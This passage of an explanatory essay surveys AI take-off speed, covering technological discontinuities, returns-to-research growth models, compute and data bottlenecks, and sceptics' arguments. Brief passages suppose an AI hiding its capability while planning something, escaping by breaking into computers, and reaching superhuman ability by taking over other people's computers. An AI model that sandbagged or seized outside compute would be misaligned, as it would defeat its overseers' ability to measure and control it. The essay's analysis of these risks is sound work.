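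The history of technology offers some support for the gradualists, though sudden jumps do happen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for jumps in 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, measured by the earlier trend, and five more brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too unclear for the departures to be remarkable. Because Grace's team was looking for jumps, these counts don't show how common jumps are.

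*A prior for technological discontinuities* estimated how often technologies make big jumps by looking at 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Twelve of them (24%) seemed to have made one. The author guessed that only about four would pass a test as strict as Grace's, and put the chance of a big jump at roughly 10% over a typical technology's lifetime. These were quick personal judgements, based mostly on Wikipedia entries. The author raised the figure to 30% for AI, without claiming any principled method.

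Several of Grace's cases involve thresholds. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships on that route until they could fly about 1,600 miles. People could have predicted the jump by following the range of aeroplanes, but not by following only the record for crossing the Atlantic.

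This is close to Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano, which is that progress can be gradual by some measure and still sudden in its effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a minor paper, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything changes. Similarly, a slightly worse version of Fermi's pile, with the control rod twelve inches further in, could not sustain a chain reaction.

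Yudkowsky also doubts that the slightly worse versions would get much use. Regulators might take longer to approve self-driving cars than AI takes to get from driving cars to superintelligence, and an AI that was planning something might pretend to be less capable than it was. Either would keep the early stages out of the economic statistics. Both matter less inside an AI company, which can use its own models for research without anybody's approval. If it used them heavily, it would have some chance of noticing that the models were getting better at the work.

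Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about fewer things than their debate suggests. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* distinguishes a sudden jump around human level from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expects both, Christiano expects the explosion without the jump, and Hanson expects neither. Whether there is a jump depends largely on how many breakthroughs remain. If only one or two remain, the last could cover much of the distance. If dozens remain, each is probably a small step, unless the last is a "missing gear" that makes all the other parts work. A computer copy of a human brain might be an example, since a copy that was 99% complete might do almost nothing useful.

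Neither side is certain. When *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* appeared, Christiano still put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the book's warning about superintelligence doesn't depend on thresholds, which mainly affect how much time people have to prepare.

### What the model releases show

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that since OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such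 reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that, on three measures together, reasoning models brought a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. So a change in method made a difference quite quickly, but progress then continued at a faster, steady rate and did not keep accelerating. Several things changed in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing time for each answer, so it is hard to say which was responsible.

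The clearest jump of 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. It said much of this probably came from a larger or better initial training run, in which case the jump might be temporary. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above that trend. This fits a one-off gain from size, though Opus 4.7 may just have been a smaller model.

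None of these jumps is close to the ten years of extra progress that Grace required for even a moderate one. But a combined score can hide a sudden gain in one important skill, such as AI research, which matters most for a hard take-off. Commenters on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, probably followed the existing trend in predicting text but could still have jumped ahead in another skill, such as writing code.

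The smooth record makes a sudden leap to human level less likely, but it can't show what will happen when AI takes over the last human tasks, because people still did some of the research behind all of these models. Fermi's instruments also showed only small rises that levelled off, until the last pull of the rod. Those rises did contain a warning, because a pile below the threshold multiplies the neutrons it receives by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The equivalent for AI would be a measurement of how much AI is already multiplying its makers' progress. Globaia reports that METR made one in November 2026, estimating that AI had about doubled progress at Anthropic.

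## Would each improvement speed up the next?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of an AI's improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. While people do the research, optimization power can grow only as fast as a company hires. Once the AI does most of the research, each improvement adds to the optimization power available for the next. But recalcitrance also rises as the easy improvements run out. Progress speeds up only if optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance.

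Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out a very fast case in 1985, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI programs then take over the researchers' jobs. When the computers become twice as fast, so do the AI researchers running on them, and they finish the next doubling in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, all the doublings are over within four years.

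After three and a half years, the computers have doubled in speed three times and are only eight times as fast as at the start. All the later doublings happen in the last six months, and the eleventh takes about 17 hours. A process like this would look slow for years and then turn into a hard take-off.

Solomonoff's calculation requires the eleventh doubling to take no more research than the first. But Ord points out that the chip industry has needed more and more labour and money to keep computers improving, and each new generation of chips takes time to manufacture. Better software can run on the chips a company already has, so recent work concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, which is runaway AI progress with the stock of chips held fixed. But ideas for better software also get harder to find, and the debate is mostly about how quickly this happens.

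### Effort against difficulty

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the problem with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. Whether the next doubling comes faster than the first depends on how many papers it takes.

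| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Steady growth | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In all three cases, ideas get harder to find and the number of AIs keeps doubling. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. In the explosion case, each takes 1.5 times as much, and the number of AIs in the model reaches infinity after eight months.

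Economists have a more general version, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

rate at which A grows = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much work the software gets out of a given stock of chips, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. As before, λ measures how well researchers' work adds up. The new symbol, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the team's percentage growth falls by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles.

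AI researchers have already used up some easy gains that could only be discovered once. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. Full automation changes that, because software efficiency then determines how much research labour there is. If C is the fixed stock of compute, the chips supply C × A of AI labour. Putting that in place of L gives

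rate at which A grows = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of A^(λ − β). More efficient software means more AI researchers, which raises the growth rate by an amount that depends on λ, but it also means that the easier ideas have already been found, which lowers the rate by an amount that depends on β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β.

Most papers express this condition using r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. This r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past research. In the toy model, r is about 1.7 for the explosion and 0.6 for the fizzle. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions pass 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 in most papers and 1.2 in Ord's.

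### Accelerating is not the same as fast

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, take about 35 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace. The tenth doubling takes less than two months, but people would have nearly three years to notice the acceleration.

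The table gives the same calculation for other values, always with a first doubling of six months.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 121 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 35 months |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 28 months |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.5 | 12 months |

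An r of 1.5 can mean 28 months or 45, because r determines only whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. The bottom row is Solomonoff's case, with ten doublings in less than a year. If λ can't exceed 1, that pace requires that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that ideas never get harder to find.

A quicker first doubling would shorten all of these times in proportion. If it took one month, the 35 months would fall to less than six, and even mild acceleration would produce a hard take-off. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months. They suggest that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because so many AI researchers would start work at once, but they offer this only as a rough estimate.

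Eth and Davidson also calculate what would follow if the first doubling took one month, ignoring duplicated work. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and ten of them take about 80 days. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. They guess that a gain of that size is roughly what chips and software together now deliver each year, but here it would come after AI could already do all the research itself. Whether a take-off happens within months therefore depends as much on how far progress speeds up when the research is automated as on whether r is above 1.

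### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r from human researchers' past progress, before AI takes over the research. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind, mostly by Epoch AI. In image recognition, the computation needed to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Comparing this with the growth in the number of researchers gives a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning under constraints), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold at once. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided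 a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4. They recommend being especially cautious about that figure.

Most of these estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and entirely new abilities, which might raise it by another factor of two. Adjusting for both brought Eth and Davidson to a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and each is big enough to move an estimate across the threshold of 1.

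*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by counting published papers in three fields. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest, 1.89 for language models, is the only one whose 90% interval (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1. The intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

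Paper counts leave out much of the relevant research. Most language models, for example, use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. The measure of results is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume that progress was constant.

They also tried a method that needs no paper counts. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. But OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so counting it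 would raise r.

These estimates are mostly about the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running one. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 combines four measures of efficiency growth and gives most weight to running costs. The highest measure alone would give an r of about 1.4, and the lowest alone would give about 0.1.

The lowest measure counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing. The researchers behind it retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold. If much of the past gain came with bigger computers, estimates from those years will be too high for a process that runs on a fixed stock of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence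 Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the condition for an explosion depends on whether extra labour can replace compute. When Ho and Whitfill make one simple allowance for this, all their estimates fall below 1.

The published central estimates cluster around 1 or somewhat above it, but the errors are too large to tell whether the true value is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill recommend running experiments instead of analyzing the same records further. For instance, a laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much the budget affects the improvements they find.

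### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to project how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. At those values, each doubling of software efficiency raises the pace of progress by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, or a 360-fold gain in efficiency. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now, nine doublings take about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

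The weakest part of this calculation is λ. Economists normally assume it is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable. But the timetable depends on their separate values. With the same r and a λ of 1, the 17 months become about 23. With a λ of 0.6, they become about 37, and efficiency has to rise a millionfold before progress is ten times as fast.

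Chan and colleagues may start from too slow a pace, however. They use today's pace, which assumes that replacing the staff with millions of AI researchers would make no immediate difference. If the first doubling after automation took one month, their nine doublings would take less than four months in all.

The timetable also needs r to stay above 1 throughout, but r must eventually fall because there is a limit to what software can get out of a given chip. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. If only 6 factors of ten are available, the 37-month timetable would use all of them by the time progress reached a tenfold pace.

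Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to be close to human level, since humans are presumably just the first animals that became clever enough to do science. The first AI that can do all AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests there will still be a lot of waste to remove.

### Before full automation

The timetables so far start once AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the work. Their test is whether progress would keep accelerating if nobody added researchers or chips. To estimate this, they multiply three quantities:

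- how much software efficiency improves in response to more research effort, which is the returns to research effort again, with compute counted as part of the effort;
- how much the effective research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Even with a high r, the product can be below 1 if better AI adds little to research, or if more efficient software adds little to AI's abilities. Good's "unquestionably" was also too strong, because even when a machine is better than any person at designing machines, the next design can be so much harder that progress slows.

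Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips. From what companies have reported about their engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see evidence that the 9% figure is rising. On this estimate, AI is speeding up its own development, but not yet enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

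They also expect growth spurts, because AI might rapidly improve one part of the training process and do little for the rest. If the code that runs on the chips now achieves 50% of what the hardware allows, perfect code would only double the speed. That improvement could come very quickly and then stop, but while it lasted it would be hard to distinguish from the start of an intelligence explosion.

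### More researchers or better ones?

Most of these models describe growth in the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. The difference matters because a hard take-off is supposed to end with a superhuman AI. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would arguably have little effect on the world.

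When training becomes cheaper, a company can spend the saving on training a more intelligent model. Chan and colleagues cover this case by assuming that a tenfold gain in training efficiency is worth ten times as many researchers, though they admit that the assumption is questionable. That figure could be too low if, as Tadepalli also argues, numbers can't fully make up for ability. Ho and Whitfill add that it could be too high, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than the computation behind it. Ord considers the labour models something of a lower bound, since an AI that could improve its own intelligence more easily than its efficiency would presumably do so.

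Whether progress counts as accelerating can also depend on the units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so those odds have grown exponentially. Some measures can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task, the average time between its mistakes is infinite, but it may be no better at anything else. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon. An infinite horizon would mean that AI could do the kind of tasks in METR's test perfectly, however long they were, which is less than being superhuman.

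### How long does one round take?

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, but an AI has to help build its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", a term physicists also use for chain reactions like the one in Fermi's pile.

In the continuous equation, any value of λ above β sends efficiency to infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes this would happen, so the equation must stop working before then. If every round takes the same time, even the mathematics no longer gives an infinity.

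Suppose an AI starts at level 1, and each round adds the square of its current level. If it improved continuously under this rule, its level would become infinite in the time of one round. With separate rounds, it only reaches level 2 by then, followed by 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 11 trillion. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the level never becomes infinite, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

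To reach infinity by a certain date, the AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then. The generation time would therefore have to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If round n takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total grows without limit. If it takes 12/n² months (12, 3, 1.3, 0.75 and so on), all the rounds fit into less than 20 months. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had found the same borderline in 1999 while refining Solomonoff's model.

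If each round of improvement is enough shorter than the last, the size of each gain hardly matters. Capability still grows without limit in a finite time when every round adds the same small amount, or when the gains shrink but their total has no limit. Even enormous gains can't produce that result if the rounds don't shorten fast enough.

Ord thinks the time each round of improvement takes is highly unlikely to fall anywhere near zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing process takes decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. Rewriting the ordinary software around a model can take seconds, but such changes soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, and each still improves the AI by a similar percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth in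 an intelligence explosion would accelerate while AI replaced human work and rounds got shorter, then continue as a very fast exponential, and finally level off.

This makes infinite growth less likely, but a hard take-off requires only enough improvement within a few months. Generation time determines how much each round has to contribute. To make software 1,000 times as efficient in six months with three-month rounds, each of the two rounds would have to produce a 32-fold gain. At the current rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, efficiency rises only about 1.6-fold in three months. With one-week rounds, a gain of about 30% per round would be enough. A laboratory that could improve its AI substantially without a long training run would be much closer to a hard take-off than one that had to retrain it every time, even if both had the same r.

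It would be hard to tell from early growth figures how far an explosion would go. Suppose an AI's capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued for a year, capability would rise about 310-fold, although this kind of growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. Whether the pattern continued would depend partly on how much shorter each round of improvement could get, which can't be inferred from past growth rates. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. He also warns that AI progress could become dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

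## What could slow the process down?

The growth equation behind most of these forecasts includes only thinking as an input to research. An AI laboratory also needs chips to test ideas, time to train each model, and data to train it on. Some of its work may also need humans. If AI added the equivalent of a million researchers overnight, the laboratory would still have the same chips the next day, and a training run would take just as long.

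### Chips for experiments

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to test 100 ideas a week. With a million researchers, it could still test only 100. The extra researchers can help by picking more promising ideas, designing better tests and learning more from each result, but nobody knows how far careful thought can replace experiments. Economists would measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and compute. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits the pace of research.

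The table shows the factor by which research output grows when a laboratory adds researchers but no chips. It uses the standard formula and gives researchers and compute equal weight at the start.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade. A company that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying much more compute for each employee, and these companies did. This method gives a σ of 2.58, which would make a software intelligence explosion possible as long as the returns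 to research effort, r, are above 1.

Whitfill and Wu's other model counts experiments instead of chips. As the leading models grow, testing an idea at close to full size costs more, and by this measure the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

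In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, an explosion is possible, but the threshold for r rises with compute's share of the research budget. If that share is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, r has to be above 3 instead of 1. Their central estimates of r for AI research ran from 1.2 to 1.9.

The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. As a result, the number of near-full-size experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first model has better data, but if it were right, the estimate of σ should not have changed when they allowed for the size of the leading training runs. It fell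 from 2.58 to about zero.

More efficient software doesn't relieve the shortage if the laboratory always wants to test at the frontier, because it reduces the computing needed for the experiments and for the full-size training run in the same proportion. Smaller experiments might relieve it. A laboratory can train a series of small models, measure how their errors shrink with size, and extend the curve to a large one. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, the same chips allow 1,000 times as many. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their second model but hold it constant, and a constant factor doesn't change whether an explosion occurs. The best reply to that model seems to be that AI could keep getting better at learning from small tests, so that the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips.

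Some improvements hardly show up in small tests. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high levels of compute but relatively small ones at low levels. A group that could run only small experiments might have passed it over. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether compute would limit progress mixed, and add that research could move towards methods that need less compute or no experiments at all.

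Better judgement about what to test would help even if σ were close to zero, but only up to a limit. Suppose one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement. An AI that ran only the successful experiments would get ten times as many improvements from the same chips. After that, it could gain only by finding bigger improvements.

### Time to train

The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a laboratory that finds a better method for the main run must wait at least that long for a finished model. It could start a new run every week and eventually finish one every week, but each model would be based on ideas that were already three months old, and the laboratory would have to divide its chips among about 13 runs at once.

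One way around this is to keep improving a model after its main training, with further reinforcement learning, better tools or better surrounding software. Judging by reasoning models, the gains can be large, though Ord expects those from surrounding software to run out soon. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far improvement after training can go.

Better software could also make training more efficient. At the current rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, an eightfold gain would take about 13 months. A laboratory that previously needed 90 days to train its best model could then reproduce it in about 11 days. But to improve on that model by doubling the effective training, the laboratory would need about 23 days, and the next doubling would take 45 days unless the software had improved further in the meantime. To allow a doubling every 23 days, the software would have to improve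 about six times as fast as it does now.

AI has already shortened training slightly. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements in 2025 that cut the time to train a language model by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. That would take about 22 hours off a three-month run.

### Data and feedback

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People also write examples for AI to learn from, but they may struggle to write useful ones for an AI that is better than they are.

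In mathematics and programming, developers get round the shortage by training models on their own successful attempts. This also works for much of AI research, but less well in biology, where checking results is slow.

An AI trained to improve AI might become superb at that without improving much at anything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the usual assumption that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after AI research is automated. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed notes that the AI industry set out to build general intelligence but now concentrates on coding and AI research.

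Even within AI research, the quick checks cover only part of the work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear right answer and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Chan and colleagues cite a more successful automated system, which came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, but for a workshop at a leading conference, where standards can be lower than for the main event. Together, the results suggest that AI could produce a passable small study but not yet a good open-ended one. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, and this weakness could shrink quickly.

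Slow feedback therefore wouldn't necessarily slow a take-off, but it could limit it to fewer fields. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. But such an AI might still be very good at breaking into computers, the skill it would need most in the classic story of an AI escaping.

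### Work that only people can do

If people keep 1% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to 100 times, however fast the AI becomes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews work by several economists who expect a similar limit across the whole economy. Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that AI could in principle send growth to infinity by generating ideas, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold it back. Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most of the forecasts, has since applied the same reasoning to research, and calls the steps that hold back the rest "weak links".

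Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. They model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still goes to infinity within six years.

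Under Amdahl's law, the share of the work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If that share halves every year, the limit doubles every year, so people slow the process only while the AI's speed grows faster than their share shrinks. Tadepalli's figures imply that the human share of AI research is halving about every 100 days, while training efficiency takes about 4.5 months to double. At those rates, the human share would shrink fast enough to avoid holding the process back.

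Six years is too long for a hard take-off, though much of the growth could come near the end, as in Solomonoff's calculation. The simulation also involves the whole economy, while a single laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could draw on only part of the network. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would delay the rest. Tadepalli's rate comes from METR's time horizon, so it holds only if success on METR's test tasks carries over to real research.

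### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far and argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep up the present pace.

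Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's total research input has grown about 3.2-fold a year. If the company stopped adding chips and staff, AI would have to supply a similar increase every year to prevent a slowdown. Millions of AI systems doing research could provide that increase for some years, but only if their work can replace both people and compute.

Estimates differ on how far the loop falls short. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI contributes 9% per index point, which is within a factor of two of the 15% required, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The two calculations may not measure exactly the same thing, and both rely on data from before full automation. Full automation could strengthen the loop considerably. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

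In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the task lengths that benchmarks suggest AI can handle with what OpenAI and Google have reported about AI use inside their own companies. By extrapolation from benchmark scores, the best AI on 1 September should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

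This is a serious problem for anyone who uses benchmark trends to predict when AI will take over the last human tasks. It is weaker evidence about how useful AI is now, because an AI that fails too often to meet the 80% standard can still save a lot of work if it is cheap to run and somebody can check the results. Critics also suggested that some of the real tasks might have been impossible, and that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't properly test whether it is ahead.

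Naam also doubts, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into a single year that AI would soon equal the best experts in every field, by 2030 at the latest. He changed his mind partly because AI had progressed rapidly in fields where answers are easy to check. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being enough like those fields, which Kapoor and colleagues doubt.

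Kapoor and colleagues' main argument is about the world outside the laboratory. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs would still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether such delays could be shortened, perhaps by doing more drug testing on computers.

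Trials, regulation, professional rules and institutional inertia mainly affect what happens after the AI or its inventions leave the laboratory, so they wouldn't prevent a jump inside it. An AI company doesn't need a clinical trial to use a new model in its own research, and it can change its working habits much faster than a health service can. Kapoor and colleagues' tests of open-ended research are relevant to a jump inside the laboratory, as are Naam's points about growing resources, the strength of the loop and performance on real work.

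Delays in the outside world can also make matters worse. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads on its own, but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, then give it to one person at a time. A superhuman AI might therefore be able to do harm faster than good.

### Days, months or years?

The table sorts the factors that could slow a take-off according to how long the take-off lasts. It assumes the take-off starts from AI roughly like today's, with people still doing some of the research.

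| Brake | Take-off in days | Take-off in months | Take-off in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Stops it, unless AI can improve greatly without a long run | Slows it | Has little effect |
| Chips for experiments | Probably stop it | Stop it if full-size tests are essential | Matter less as companies buy more chips |
| Data and feedback | Limit it to fields with quick checks | Limit it mostly to those fields | Slow it in some fields |
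| Tasks only people can do | Stop it | Stop it unless AI learns them first | Stop it only if AI never learns them |
| Trials, regulation and habits | Don't affect the laboratory | Barely affect the laboratory | Slow AI's effects on the world |

A take-off lasting days leaves no time to train even one large new model. The AI would have to become far superhuman through changes made after training and better software around it, or by taking over other people's computers, as in Yudkowsky's example. That looks very unlikely with today's kind of AI, but it might not be with the future kind that *Foom & Doom 1* describes.

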